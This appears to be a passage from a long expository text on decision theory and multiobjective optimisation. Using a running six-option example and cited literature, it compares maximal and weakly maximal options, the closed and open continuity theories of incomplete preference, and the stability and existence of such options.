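Infinitely many options create another difficulty, because a search may examine only those close to the candidate. Researchers call an option Pareto stationary, or Pareto critical, if no direction of movement from it increases every utility at a positive rate. *Point Convergence Analysis of the Accelerated Gradient Method for Multiobjective Optimization* (2025) restates the standard result that every weakly maximal option is critical. It also restates that every critical option is weakly maximal if the utilities are concave, and maximal if they are strictly concave.

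Concavity helps because any improvement far from the candidate then implies one nearby. If some distant option x raises every utility, moving a tenth of the way towards x achieves at least a tenth of each gain. The set of options must also be convex, so that the intermediate points are available. Tanabe and colleagues use this to make the weak test easier to solve. They subtract from the smallest gain a penalty proportional to the squared distance from the candidate. A tenth of the way towards x, the penalty is only a hundredth of its value at x, so the test can still detect a real improvement close enough to the candidate.

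Concavity alone doesn't guarantee strict maximality. Suppose the options are the points (p, q) of the unit square, with u₁ = p and u₂ = q. No movement from (1, ½) can raise u₁, so that option is critical and weakly maximal. But (1, 1) is better and is the only maximal option, while every option on the top and right edges is weakly maximal. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) has an example on a square with two maximal options and line segments of weakly maximal ones.

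### What other authors call these notions

Most work on optimisation uses terms other than "maximal" and "weakly maximal". *Pareto sensitivity, most-changing sub-fronts, and knee solutions* (Giovannelli, Raimundo and Vicente, 2026) follows the most common usage, which calls a maximal option efficient or Pareto optimal and its vector nondominated. The paper adds "weakly" for the weak notion. The table shows which of the six options each term describes under the default cone.

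| Term | Meaning | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient, Pareto optimal, nondominated, noninferior | maximal | A, B, C |
| Weakly efficient, weakly Pareto optimal, weakly nondominated | weakly maximal | A, B, C, D, F |
| Strictly efficient | no other option is at least as high on every utility, even one with the same vector | A, B, C |
| Strongly efficient, ideal | at least as high as every option on every utility | none |
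| Dominated | some option is at least as high on every utility and higher on one | D, E, F |
| Strictly dominated | some option is higher on every utility | E |
| Weakly dominated | some option is at least as high on every utility | all six |

Tan and colleagues use **strictly efficient** for the stronger condition in the table, which also excludes ties in the whole vector. Maximality and strict efficiency agree on the six options because no two have the same vector. But suppose a seventh option, B′, also has (3, 3). B and B′ are both maximal, since neither improves on the other, but neither is strictly efficient. Someone who took "strictly efficient" to mean "maximal" would find only A and C and miss B, the only one of the original six that is maximal under the wider cone.

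*Set-based Robust Optimization of Uncertain Multiobjective Problems via Epigraphical Reformulations* (2022) uses "strongly efficient" for a best option, which Luc calls ideal. Elsewhere, "strongly Pareto optimal" often means maximal, as opposed to weakly maximal. A request for strong solutions could therefore return either A, B and C or nothing.

In Ehrgott's definitions, "weakly nondominated" means "not strictly dominated", so the test for weak maximality uses strict dominance. One vector weakly dominates another if it is at least as good in every component. Every vector therefore weakly dominates itself, and no vector would qualify if "weakly nondominated" meant "not weakly dominated".

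The symbol ≤ has a similar problem. Ehrgott, like Tan and colleagues, uses it between vectors to mean "no larger in any component, and not equal". Tanabe and colleagues allow equality. "No x has F(x) ≤ F(x*)" correctly defines efficiency in the first notation, but no option can meet it in the second, because x = x* always satisfies the inequality. Tanabe and colleagues therefore add the condition F(x) ≠ F(x*).

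Most of these authors minimise costs, as does much of the software. Entering the six utility vectors into such a program without changing their signs gives E and F as efficient and A and C as only weakly efficient. Multiplying every utility by −1 first gives A, B and C as the efficient options.

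## Decide what counts as strict preference

Under the default cone, D and F are weakly maximal but not maximal, and no test can determine whether a decision-maker with these utilities might sensibly choose them. For D, this depends on whether B, which has the same u₁ and one more point of u₂, is better. Two theories of incomplete preferences over lotteries imply opposite answers. Both represent preferences by a set of utility functions and they share most of their axioms, but they treat a tie on one of the functions differently.

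### At least as good on every utility

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok start from weak preference. In their representation, the decision-maker has a set U of utility functions, and a lottery p is at least as good as a lottery q if and only if

E(p, u) ≥ E(q, u) for every u in U,

where E(p, u) is the expected utility of p according to u. The decision-maker therefore strictly prefers p to q when no expected utility is lower at p and at least one is higher, which is Pareto strict preference. With U = {u₁, u₂}, B is better than D, and the maximal options are the K-maximal ones, A, B and C.

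*Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2014) states the theorem for finitely many outcomes. A preference over lotteries has such a representation exactly when it is reflexive and transitive and satisfies the independence and continuity axioms. Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes how they compare. For example, someone must find B at least as good as D if and only if they find a coin toss between B and E at least as good as one between D and E.

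Continuity here means closed continuity. If the lotteries p₁, p₂, … converge to p, the lotteries q₁, q₂, … converge to q, and each pₙ is at least as good as qₙ, then p is at least as good as q.

These are the standard axioms of expected utility theory without completeness, except that the continuity axiom is slightly stronger. Adding completeness would reduce U to a single function.

The proof applies the tools used for the ordering cone to probabilities instead of utilities. Independence implies that the comparison depends only on p − q, the list of changes in the outcomes' probabilities, and that scaling these changes up or down makes no difference. The changes that are at least as good as no change therefore form a convex cone, and closed continuity makes this cone closed. A closed convex cone is determined by its dual cone. Each vector in the dual assigns a number to every outcome, so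 it is a utility function. The earlier sections assumed that the decision-maker had utilities, but this proof derives them from the preference.

The set U is not unique, but the alternatives are limited. We can rescale a utility function, add a constant to it, or enlarge U with weighted averages of its functions and limits of such averages. For example, adding u₁ + u₂ to {u₁, u₂} changes no comparison.

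With infinitely many outcomes, whether the theorem holds depends on what it means for lotteries to converge. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, settled a question that Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok had left open about lotteries that each have finitely many possible outcomes. The theorem still holds if the set of all outcomes is finite or countably infinite, but if the set is uncountable, some preferences satisfy the axioms and have no representation. This doesn't contradict the original theorem, which covers some uncountable sets of outcomes, because that theorem uses a looser notion of convergence. More sequences converge under the looser notion, which makes the continuity axiom stronger.

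### Better on every utility

Evren starts from strict preference. The decision-maker strictly prefers p to q if and only if

E(p, u) > E(q, u) for every u in U,

and is indifferent if the two expected utilities are equal for every u in U. B and D tie on u₁ and differ on u₂, so the decision-maker is indecisive between them. This is unanimous strict preference, and its maximal options are the weakly maximal ones, A, B, C, D and F.

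Strict preference must be transitive, it must hold between at least one pair of lotteries, and no lottery may be better than itself. Independence applies to strict preference and to indifference. The important change is that continuity becomes open continuity, meaning that if p is better than q, then every lottery sufficiently close to p is better than q, and p is better than every lottery sufficiently close to q.

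Strict preference alone doesn't determine which of the remaining pairs are indifferent and which are indecisive, so one more axiom concerns indifference. If some lotteries better than q come arbitrarily close to p, and some lotteries worse than q do too, then p and q must be indifferent. Evren shows that, given the other axioms, this is equivalent to requiring indifference whenever p and q have the same set of better lotteries and the same set of worse lotteries, and neither set is empty.

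The theorem gives a compact set U, which means a closed and bounded set when there are finitely many outcomes. Compactness helps when U is infinite, because one lottery's lead over another in expected utility then has a smallest value among the functions in U. If every lead is positive, so is the smallest. A change that raises every utility therefore raises them all by at least some fixed positive amount, so the two meanings of "raises every utility" that differed for an endless series of future years are the same here.

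### Why one preference cannot have both kinds of continuity

It would be natural to ask for both closed and open continuity, as we can with complete preferences. B and D show why we can't have both here. Consider two lotteries that are almost certain to give B:

- 99% B and 1% A, with expected utilities (3.01, 2.98)
- 99% B and 1% C, with expected utilities (2.98, 3.01)

The lottery between A and B is higher on both utilities than D, which is at (3, 2), so it is better than D under either theory. It stays better for every positive chance of A, and it converges to B as that chance shrinks to zero. By closed continuity, B must be at least as good as D.

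The second lottery has a lower u₁ than D however small the chance of C, so it is not better than D. By open continuity, B is not better than D either, since otherwise lotteries close enough to B would also be better than D.

Both conditions could hold only if B and D were indifferent. The first lottery is better than D, so by transitivity it would then also be better than B. But its u₂ is below B's, so it is not better than B. One of the two continuity axioms therefore has to be dropped.

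Schmeidler (1971), in *A Condition for the Completeness of Partial Preference Relations*, proved that the conflict is general. As Giarlotta and Watson (2020) state the theorem in *A bi-preference interplay between transitivity and completeness*, a reflexive and transitive preference on a connected set, with at least one strict preference, is complete if two conditions hold for every x. The options at least as good as x form a closed set, as do the options that x is at least as good as. The options better than x form an open set, as do the options worse than x.

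A set is connected if its only subsets that are both open and closed are the empty set and the whole set. The set of lotteries over some outcomes is connected, because we can turn any lottery into any other by shifting probability gradually. The set of six options by itself is not connected, and any preference among them satisfies both kinds of continuity. The conflict appears only when options can vary gradually, as lotteries can.

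Suppose that x is better than y, and that v and w are a pair between which the decision-maker is indecisive. The proof derives a contradiction:

1. Consider the options that are better than y or worse than x. These are an open set. Allowing indifference as well adds nothing, because an option indifferent to y is worse than x, and one indifferent to x is better than y. The set is therefore also closed. It isn't empty, since it contains x, so it contains every option.
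2. In particular, v is better than y or worse than x. Suppose it is better than y. Applying the first step to v and y shows that w is better than y or worse than v. The decision-maker is indecisive between v and w, so w must be better than y.
3. Now consider the options worse than both v and w, which include y. Allowing indifference again adds nothing, because an option indifferent to v and no better than w would make w at least as good as v. This set is also open, closed and non-empty, so it contains every option. But it cannot contain v, which is not worse than itself.

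If v is instead worse than x, the same argument works with all the preferences reversed. Giarlotta and Watson observe that the order and the topology play separate roles. The continuity assumptions make the strict and weak versions of a set equal, and connectedness then implies that the set is either empty or the whole space.

In *Continuity and Completeness under Risk*, Dubra (2010) proved a version for lotteries over finitely many outcomes that needs only simple mixtures. His closed condition requires that the probabilities at which a mixture of two lotteries is at least as good as a third form a closed set. The open condition, called the Archimedean axiom, requires that if p is better than q, then for any third lottery r, some mixture of p and r is also better than q. If a preference satisfies independence and ranks at least one lottery strictly above another, then any two of the closed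 condition, the Archimedean axiom and completeness imply the third. Pareto strict preference fails the Archimedean axiom, since B is better than D but no mixture of B and C is better than D.

Aumann's drinker is indecisive between cocoa and a coffee-or-tea lottery when the chance of tea is between 40% and 60%, and the open and closed theories disagree only about the two end points. At exactly 40%, cocoa ties with the lottery on one scale and is ahead on the other, so it is better under the closed theory but not under the open one. A practical experiment is unlikely to detect this difference. But exact ties are common when utilities count things, such as lives saved or rooms in a house, and then the choice of theory can determine whether an option like D stays on the list.

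### One-way utilities

Aumann's single utility function has to meet weaker conditions than either representation. It must give p a higher expected utility than q whenever p is better, and give them equal expected utilities whenever the agent is indifferent between them. It may also rank p above q when p is not better, as u₁ + u₂ does in ranking B above A. That sum meets Aumann's conditions under either theory.

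Outside the theory of lotteries, economists call this a Richter–Peleg representation. Gorno and Monteiro (2026) explain in *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* that any option that maximises it is maximal, but equal values can mean either indifference or indecision. They prove that whenever such a function exists, we can choose one for each set of options whose maximisers are exactly that set's maximal options. For the six options and Pareto strict preference, we could assign 3 to A, B and C, 2 to D and F, and 1 to E.

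This function respects every preference among the six options, but not every preference among lotteries. B is better than a coin toss between A and C, which gives 2.5 on both utilities, yet the function assigns 3 to both B and the coin toss. A one-way utility for the lotteries must be a weighted sum of u₁ and u₂, up to a constant, and no such sum reaches its maximum at all three of A, B and C.

Some preferences have no one-way utility. Gorno and Monteiro give the example of someone who compares points in a square by their first coordinate and uses the second only to break ties. Each value of the first coordinate would need its own interval of utilities, and these intervals could not overlap. There are uncountably many such values, but only countably many non-overlapping intervals fit on a line. With countably many options, a one-way utility exists unless a cycle of weak preferences contains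 a strict one.

The two theories differ on which weighted sums are one-way utilities. Under unanimous strict preference, any non-negative weights work as long as they aren't both zero, so u₁ alone is a one-way utility. Under Pareto strict preference, both weights have to be positive, and u₁ alone fails because it ties B with D although B is better.

We can therefore express the difference between the theories entirely in terms of which utilities belong to U. Let U contain every average λu₁ + (1 − λ)u₂ with λ strictly between 0 and 1, but neither u₁ nor u₂ itself. B is better than D on each of these averages, by 1 − λ. In general, being better on every utility in this U is equivalent to Pareto strict preference with u₁ and u₂. If we add u₁ and u₂ to U, being better on every utility becomes unanimous strict preference, and B is no longer better than D because they tie on u₁.

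Adding the end points makes no difference to Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's rule, because if one lottery is at least as good as another for every λ below 1, it is also at least as good at λ = 1.

The U without end points is not compact, since B's lead of 1 − λ has no smallest value. Evren uses Schmeidler's theorem to show that no compact set could replace it. If a compact set of one-way utilities represents a preference by Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's rule, then whenever p is better than q, p's smallest lead is positive, so small changes to either lottery cannot undo the preference. This gives open continuity, and the rule gives closed continuity. By the theorem, a preference with both properties must be complete or contain no strict preferences. A compact set that represents any other preference must include a function like u₁, which ties some pair that the decision-maker ranks.

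We should therefore ask a decision-maker who supplies bounds on the weights whether the bounds themselves are acceptable weightings. If neither utility may have more than twice the weight of the other, A ties with B when u₁ has exactly twice the weight of u₂ and is worse than B at every other permitted weighting. A remains a possible choice if the decision-maker might act on a weighting of exactly two to one, but B is better than A if weightings become unacceptable at that point.

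### Strict preference as a separate relation

So far strict preference has been the one-sided part of weak preference, where p is at least as good as q but not the other way round. *Subjective Expected Utility With Incomplete Preferences* (Galaabaatar and Karni, 2013), which extends expected utility theory to unsettled beliefs and tastes, belongs to a line of work that drops this definition. According to Evren, a companion paper by Galaabaatar and Karni uses his rule for strict preference between lotteries, and independently proves the representation for finitely many outcomes with a best and a worst lottery. They define weak preference differently. The decision-maker weakly prefers p to q if they strictly prefer to q everything they strictly prefer to p.

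Suppose there is also a prize worth (5, 5). Anything higher than B on both utilities is also higher than D on both, so the decision-maker weakly prefers B to D. They do not weakly prefer D to B, because the lottery with 99% B and 1% A is better than D but not better than B. Weak preference therefore holds in only one direction, but the decision-maker does not strictly prefer B to D because the two tie on u₁.

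The prize worth (5, 5) is needed because without it no lottery over the six options would be better than B, so B would pass the test against everything, including A, by default. Assuming that a best lottery exists avoids this.

| Pair | Lead of B | Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok | Evren | Galaabaatar and Karni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and E | (2, 2) | strictly prefers B | strictly prefers B | strictly prefers B |
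| B and D | (0, 1) | strictly prefers B | indecisive | weakly but not strictly prefers B |
| B and A | (−1, 2) | indecisive | indecisive | indecisive |
| B and its duplicate B′ | (0, 0) | indifferent | indifferent | indifferent |

Karni (2011), in *Continuity, completeness and the definition of weak preferences*, shows that this definition lets incomplete preferences keep all the continuity properties of complete ones while still distinguishing indifference from indecision. Schmeidler's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns a weak preference and its own asymmetric part. Here the weak preference is closed, but the open relation is not its asymmetric part.

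However, the definition doesn't make clear what the decision-maker would choose. Offered only B and D, someone who rejects an option only if they strictly prefer another might choose either. Someone who rejects an option if they weakly prefer another to it, but don't weakly prefer it to the other, must choose B. Evren points out that the first person behaves as in his own theory, and the second as in Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's. Using two relations satisfies both kinds of continuity, but we still have to decide which relation determines choice.

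Theorists also disagree about whether to start from weak or strict preference. With complete preferences the choice doesn't matter, since we can define "x is at least as good as y" as "y is not better than x". Rechenauer (2008), in *On the non-equivalence of weak and strict preference*, objects that this definition makes weak preference complete. Applied to A and B, it would treat indecision as indifference, which the example of the sweetened option B⁺ showed to be wrong. Rechenauer takes this as a reason to treat weak preference as more fundamental. Galaabaatar and Karni's definition weakens the argument, because it derives weak preference from strict preference without forcing completeness.

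Gerasimou (2013), in *On continuity of incomplete preferences*, compares starting from weak preference with starting from strict preference through their continuity conditions. The condition is closed for weak preference and open for strict preference, and the two are equivalent only when preferences are complete. Giarlotta and Watson report that Gerasimou took the opposite view to Rechenauer, and concluded from Schmeidler's theorem that starting from weak preference leads to counter-intuitive predictions about behaviour.

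### Unsettled beliefs

Bewley's rule for unsettled beliefs has the same structure. The decision-maker strictly prefers one act to another if the first has higher expected utility under every probability distribution in the set. Evren notes that strict preference was open in Bewley's original version, as it is in Evren's own theory, but that most later theoretical work adopted the closed version. In that version, one act is at least as good as another if its expected utility is at least as high under every distribution.

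The farmer with two forecasts can face the choice between B and D. Her hardy crop is worth 3 in any weather. Suppose another crop is worth 3⅓ in a wet year and 1⅔ in a dry one. Its expected utility is 3 under the forecast that gives an 80% chance of a wet year, and 2 under the forecast that gives a 20% chance. She does not prefer the hardy crop under Bewley's original rule, because the two crops tie under the wetter forecast, but she does prefer it under the closed rule.

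As with the weights, the answer depends on whether the range includes its endpoint. The hardy crop is ahead at any chance of a wet year below 80%. She could sensibly plant the other crop if 80% is a forecast she might act on, but she should prefer the hardy one if she believes only that the chance is below 80%.

Nau (2006) points out in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* that when both beliefs and tastes are unsettled, the set of probability–utility pairs is typically not convex, although sets of probabilities alone or of utilities alone typically are. Suppose one pair gives a wet year an 80% chance and a certain prize a utility of 0.2, while another gives them 20% and 0.8. Receiving the prize only in a wet year has an expected utility of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 under the first pair and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 under the second. Receiving it only in a dry year has an expected utility of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04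 under the first and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 under the second.

Averaging the two pairs gives 0.16 for a wet year and 0.34 for a dry one, with a 50% chance of each, so the prize must be worth 0.32 in wet years and 0.68 in dry ones. The average therefore makes the prize's value depend on the weather, although neither original pair does. Nau works with closed weak preference and shows that the usual axioms guarantee only that the representing set contains at least one ordinary pair. Representing the preference by ordinary pairs alone requires a stronger axiom.

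### A coalition or several possible selves

Evren interprets each theory differently, and likens someone who fits Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's representation to a coalition of distinct people who follow the Pareto rule. Between B and D, the member with utility u₁ is indifferent and the member with utility u₂ prefers B, so the coalition chooses B.

Evren's own representation describes a person with several possible selves, any of whom may make the decision. A utility function describes a possible self if the person might act as though maximising it. Maximising it must never lead the person to choose an option they regard as worse than another available one, so it has to be a one-way utility. If u₁ describes one of the selves, that self might choose D over B, so the person can't regard B as better than D.

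Which picture applies depends on whether an indifferent member steps aside or blocks the change, not on how many people are involved. A committee might adopt a proposal only if every member votes for it, and indifferent members might abstain. If D is the existing policy, B would then fail to replace it. Evren's application to social planning uses the blocking version, where one outcome dominates another only if every agent strictly prefers it.

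Some Pareto conditions don't secure B either. Danan and colleagues use one that requires society to find p at least as good as q whenever every individual does. They show that, under a technical closedness assumption, society's utilities are then weighted sums of utilities drawn from the individuals' sets, with non-negative weights, some of which can be zero. A society that adopted only u₁ would satisfy the condition and be indifferent between B and D.

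Leonetti gives the example of buying a car, where price, fuel efficiency, safety and style all matter. These are the buyer's own concerns, and she has all of them at once. If two cars differ only in safety, she has no reason to prefer the less safe one, so the Pareto rule fits this case.

Leonetti also mentions the interpretation on which the decision-maker is unsure of their future tastes. This interpretation also supports the Pareto rule, although it sounds like the possible selves. If you don't know whether your tastes will be u₁ or u₂, choosing B instead of D loses you nothing under u₁ and gains you a point under u₂. Choosing D makes sense only if the self that makes the choice already has tastes u₁ and gives no weight to u₂.

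Incompleteness can also lie in what an observer knows, since, as Danan and colleagues note, people may have complete preferences that are only partly identified in practice. Suppose the evidence is compatible with u₁, u₂ and every weighted average of them. An observer listing everything the person might choose has to include D, because someone with utility u₁ might choose it. An adviser choosing for that person on the same evidence should choose B, since it is at least as good as D under every one of these utilities.

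## Weigh weak against strict maximality

In the example, the two notions differ only on D and F, because they tie with B and A on u₁. Whether the decision-maker is more like a coalition or several possible selves settles some of these cases. Other considerations, such as the effect of small changes in the options or utilities, bear on the choice between the notions under either reading.

### Utilities that cannot all rise

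Xia (2023), in *Optimal Consumption–Investment Problems under Time-Varying Incomplete Preferences*, studies an investor who can't say exactly how much luxuries matter compared with necessities. Xia defines both notions with a cone but works with the weak one, under which a policy is good enough once no other policy raises utility for all the investor's possible tastes at the same time. The argument for this has four steps:

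1. If x is weakly maximal, then for every alternative y, at least one utility is no higher at y than at x.
2. Someone acting on that utility has no reason to switch from x to y.
3. If someone acting on one of the decision-maker's utilities has no reason to switch, the decision-maker doesn't have to switch.
4. So the decision-maker may choose x.

Step 1 only restates the definition, but the utility in it can differ from one alternative to the next. For D, the utility is u₁ against B or C and u₂ against A or F.

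Step 2 is true, but having no reason to switch is different from having a reason to stay. Someone acting on u₂ would object to replacing D with A because they would lose a point. Nobody would object to replacing D with B, yet indifference alone is enough to keep D weakly maximal.

The argument therefore rests on step 3. If each utility describes a possible self, a tie is enough to permit D when B is the only alternative, as in the previous section. But this doesn't extend to all six options. The self with u₁ would choose A or F, the self with u₂ would choose C, and a self who gives weight to both would choose B over D. For each alternative, some self ranks D at least as high, but no self would choose D from all six. F passes this stricter test because it ties with A for the highest u₁.

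Evren proves that in a convex set of lotteries, every weakly maximal lottery is best for some self, if weighted averages of selves also count as selves. In a short list of separate options, any option that some self would choose is weakly maximal, but a weakly maximal option may not be best for any self.

Step 3 also holds for a committee that needs every member's vote to make a change, as in the previous section. *Maximal Elements of Preferences on Compact Spaces from Optimization of One-Way Utilities* (Bosi, Sbaiz and Zuanon, 2026) mentions the European Union's requirement of unanimous affirmative votes to admit new members.

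### Small changes in the options or the utilities

Suppose the available vectors form the segment from q = (0, 1) to (1, 1 − 1/n). Moving along the segment from q raises u₁ and lowers u₂, so every point on it, including q, is maximal. As n grows, the far end approaches (1, 1). On the limiting segment u₂ is 1 everywhere, so (1, 1) is better than q, and q is no longer maximal. But q is weakly maximal on every segment, including the limiting one, because u₂ never exceeds 1.

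Evren shows that such limits preserve weak maximality when strict preference is open. Suppose that pₙ is weakly maximal in Kₙ, and that pₙ converges to p while the sets Kₙ converge to K. If some r in K were higher than p on every utility, then for large n the set Kₙ would contain an option close to r that was higher than pₙ on every utility, so pₙ would not be weakly maximal in Kₙ. If every Kₙ equals K, it follows that the weakly maximal options form a closed subset of K.

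Ordinary utility maximisation has the same stability, by Berge's Maximum Theorem. Gorno and Rivello (2020), in *A Maximum Theorem for Incomplete Preferences*, point out that the standard proofs that a game or an economy has an equilibrium depend on it. In their example, Ann has a budget of 1 and two utilities, q₁ + q₂ and q₁ + 2q₂, where q₁ and q₂ are the amounts of two goods. The first good costs 1. If the second costs 1.01, spending everything on the first gives the utility vector (1, 1), and spending everything on the second gives about (0.99, 1.98). Buying only the first good is maximal whenever the second costs more than 1. When the second also costs 1, buying only the second gives (1, 2), so buying only the first is no longer maximal.

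In another of their examples, the options stay fixed while a utility changes. The options are the numbers x from 0 to 1, u₁ is x, and u₂ is the squared distance from x to a point slightly above ½. The option 0 is farthest from that point, so it is maximal. If the point moves down to ½, 0 and 1 are equally far from it and 1 has the higher u₁, so 0 is no longer maximal.

It isn't clear that Ann's case counts against strict maximality. At equal prices she can double her second utility without reducing the first, and a rule that still permits her to buy only the first good is stable because it gives this improvement no weight.

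Stability in this sense also works in only one direction. It guarantees that the limit of permitted options is permitted, but an option that was not permitted before can become permitted in the limit. Suppose the menu contains only D and an option worth (3 + 1/n, 3). For every n, D is lower on both utilities, so neither notion permits it. In the limit the other option becomes B, and weak maximality permits D while strict maximality still rejects it. Ordinary utility maximisation also admits new options in the limit, but only when they have become exactly as good as the old ones, whereas D is still one point below B on u₂.

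Stability is most useful when the utilities are only estimates. An option is weakly maximal exactly when it passes the tolerance test described earlier at every positive tolerance, so the weak list contains every option that a tiny error might have kept off the strict list. But an error could equally well have gone the other way. If D's u₁ is really 2.999, B is ahead of D on both utilities, and D is not even weakly maximal.

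#### When strict maximality is stable too

Gorno and Rivello also give conditions under which a limit of strictly maximal options is itself strictly maximal. The preference must stay fixed, the sets of options must be convex, and there must be finitely many utilities, all continuous and strictly quasiconcave. A utility is strictly quasiconcave if any point between two different options has higher utility than at least one of them.

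The conditions make the two notions agree. If y is at least as high as x on every utility and higher on at least one, then the point halfway between x and y is higher than x on every utility. Any option that isn't maximal therefore isn't weakly maximal either.

Lotteries don't meet these conditions, because expected utility is linear in the probabilities, so a mixture of two lotteries that tie on u₁ also ties with them on u₁. Stability therefore remains an argument for weak maximality when the options are lotteries, as they are in both theories of strict preference described earlier.

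#### Closed sets

The strictly maximal options need not form a closed set. *An Approximate Dynamic Programming Approach to Adversarial Online Learning* (2016) proves that with two utilities they do if the set of available vectors is closed and convex. Suppose that maximal vectors vₙ converge to v, and that another available vector w equals v on u₂ and is higher on u₁. For large n, vₙ is lower than w on u₁, so it must be higher on u₂ to be maximal. Some points between vₙ and w are then higher than v on both utilities, and convexity makes them available. Any such point is also higher on both utilities than the vectors in the sequence that are close enough to v, so those vectors cannot be maximal.

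With three utilities, a vector can remain unbeaten because it is ahead on the third. Evren cites the 1953 examples of Kenneth Arrow, Edward Barankin and David Blackwell. The online learning paper describes a solid of this kind. Restated for utilities, it consists of the half-disc with u₁ = 0, u₃ ≥ 0 and u₂² + u₃² ≤ 1, and every point on the line segments joining the half-disc to (5, 1, 0).

This set is compact and convex. The vectors (0, 0.8, 0.6) and (0, 0.96, 0.28) lie on the rounded edge of the half-disc, and both are maximal, because moving towards (5, 1, 0) raises u₁ but lowers u₃. Maximal vectors further along the edge converge to (0, 1, 0), which is not maximal because (5, 1, 0) matches it on u₂ and u₃ and exceeds it by 5 on u₁. (0, 1, 0) is still weakly maximal, because no vector in the set has u₂ above 1.

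Including (0, 1, 0) makes the set closed, which is useful in a proof. But someone who chose (0, 1, 0) would lose five points of u₁ and gain nothing.

Daniilidis, De Bernardi and Miglierina (2024), in *ABB Theorems*, use "strict maximality" for a different notion. They prove that this notion is equivalent to ordinary maximality when the ordering cone has a bounded base, which is a bounded convex slice that meets every ray of the cone exactly once.

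### When such options exist

If the available vectors fill the open unit square, where u₁ and u₂ are both strictly between 0 and 1, no option is maximal or weakly maximal, because another is always slightly higher on both utilities. If the vectors are the points (x, 1), with x from 0 up to but excluding 1, every option is weakly maximal because no other has a higher u₂, but none is maximal because another always has a higher x and the same u₂.

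A weakly maximal option exists whenever at least one utility reaches a maximum, because no other option can be better on every utility than the one that reaches it. If the options have utility vectors (1, t) for all t ≥ 0, u₂ has no upper limit, but every option is weakly maximal because all of them maximise u₁. *Existence of Weak Pareto Efficient Solutions of a Vector Optimization Problem* (2024) extends this idea to more complicated sets, using conditions that bound only some of the objectives.

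Strict maximality needs a stronger condition, but it is enough for the set of utility vectors to be compact, because the sum of the utilities then reaches a maximum, and any option that maximises the sum is maximal.

Bosi and colleagues list more general conditions under which a compact set of options has a maximal option. For example, it is enough that the options at least as good as x always form a closed set, or that the options worse than x always form an open set. With finitely many continuous utilities, Pareto strict preference meets the closed condition and unanimous strict preference meets the open one. Each notion therefore has at least one maximal option, so existence is not a reason to prefer either. Bevilacqua, Bosi and Zuanon (2018), in *Multiobjective Optimization, Scalarization, and Maximal Elements of Preorders*, also study the existence of both kinds of maximal option through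 the preference relations that the objectives define.

*On the existence and the stability of solutions in nonsmooth vector optimization* (Tran, Le and Nguyen, 2025) gives a condition for the weakly maximal set to be non-empty and compact when the set of options is unbounded. In terms of utilities, the condition is that every utility eventually falls at least in proportion to distance in every direction in which the options extend without limit.

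The proof that the set is bounded uses the same observation as step 1 of the argument above. Suppose weakly maximal options x₁, x₂, … went off to infinity, and fix some other option x₀. Each xₖ must be at least as high as x₀ on some utility. Since there are finitely many utilities, one of them must be at least as high at xₖ as at x₀ for infinitely many k. That utility would stay at or above its value at x₀ while those options went off to infinity, contrary to the condition. Tran and colleagues also study how adding a small linear term to the objectives changes the weakly maximal set.

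### Objections to weak maximality

#### It permits F

A gives the decision-maker as much u₁ as F and one more point of u₂, and no utility ranks F above A. Salomon and colleagues say that maximal options are more desirable in practice for this reason, although weakly maximal ones help to describe what many algorithms produce.

Two shapes from *Characterization of the equality of weak efficiency and efficiency* (2019) show where the extra options come from. Restated for utilities, the first has corners (2, 1), (1, 2), (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the second has corners (2, 0), (2, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 2). In both, the maximal vectors are those on the edge between (2, 1) and (1, 2). In the first shape, no other vectors are weakly maximal. In the second, the vectors on two more edges are also weakly maximal, one running straight down from (2, 1) and the other running left from (1, 2). Apart from those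 two corners, every vector on these edges is worse than the corner its edge starts from on one utility and equal to it on the other, just as F is worse than A.

One reply is that a self with utility u₁ might choose F, but only if that self doesn't use u₂ even to break ties.

Weak maximality could also be defended as only a first screening. Evren mentions models of behaviour in which people first find the maximal options and then choose among them by a second criterion. But if the second criterion removes F because A is better on u₂, it removes F for the same reason strict maximality does.

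The objection is decisive when one person cares about both utilities at once, or when an adviser chooses for someone who does. It does not apply to predictions of what someone with utility u₁ might do.

#### One constant utility permits everything

Suppose the decision-maker adds a third utility, u₃, which is 1 if an option meets a legal safety standard and 0 if it doesn't, and all six options meet it. No option scores higher than another on u₃, so every option is weakly maximal, even E, which scores two points lower than B on both other utilities. The strictly maximal options stay the same, because u₃ is equal for all six.

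Leaving out any utility that is constant over the available options does not fully solve the problem. If F fails the safety standard, u₃ is no longer constant and so is not left out, yet E still has the highest possible u₃ and is still weakly maximal. In general, weak maximality permits every option that shares the top value of any one utility. Such ties are common when criteria are pass–fail tests or ratings with a ceiling.

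Evren's axioms don't prevent this. They require some pair of lotteries that all the utilities rank the same way, so no utility can be constant over every lottery. But u₃ can meet this requirement if some outcome off the menu fails the standard and is also worse on u₁ and u₂.

More generally, adding a utility never removes an option from the weak list, because an alternative that is better on every utility in the longer list is also better on every utility in the shorter one. But adding a utility can remove an option from the strict list, as happens to B if a third utility is higher at its duplicate, B′.

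A defender of weak maximality can accept the result and say that a self who cares only about the safety standard might choose E. This is consistent, but few people would regard a pass–fail test as a self. The objection is decisive when the utilities are a list of criteria, but it fails when each utility belongs to someone who can block a change, such as a member of a committee that must agree unanimously.

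#### It ignores the Pareto order of its own utilities

Evren concedes that his strict preference has a normative disadvantage. One lottery can have an expected utility at least as high as another's for every utility function in the set without being at least as good. He accepts this in order to find all the choosable lotteries in a convex set by maximising one utility function at a time, and considers the trade-off reasonable if a representation theorem is an analytical tool rather than a normative statement.

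That defence is adequate for an economist who wants to describe or predict choices, but it doesn't help a person deciding what to choose, because being easy to find is no reason to want D. That person could add that only one self will act, so the Pareto order, which combines the views of all the selves, is irrelevant. But someone unsure of their future tastes still has the reason given earlier to choose B.

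#### A slightly wider cone

One way to answer all three objections is to keep weak maximality but widen the ordering cone. Weidner (2017), in *Proper Efficiency and Cone Efficiency*, proves that an option is properly maximal in Henig's sense exactly when it is weakly maximal under some convex cone whose interior contains every non-zero element of the original cone.

For example, suppose the decision-maker would give up 0.01 of either utility to gain a full point of the other. A change (z₁, z₂) is then at least as good as no change if

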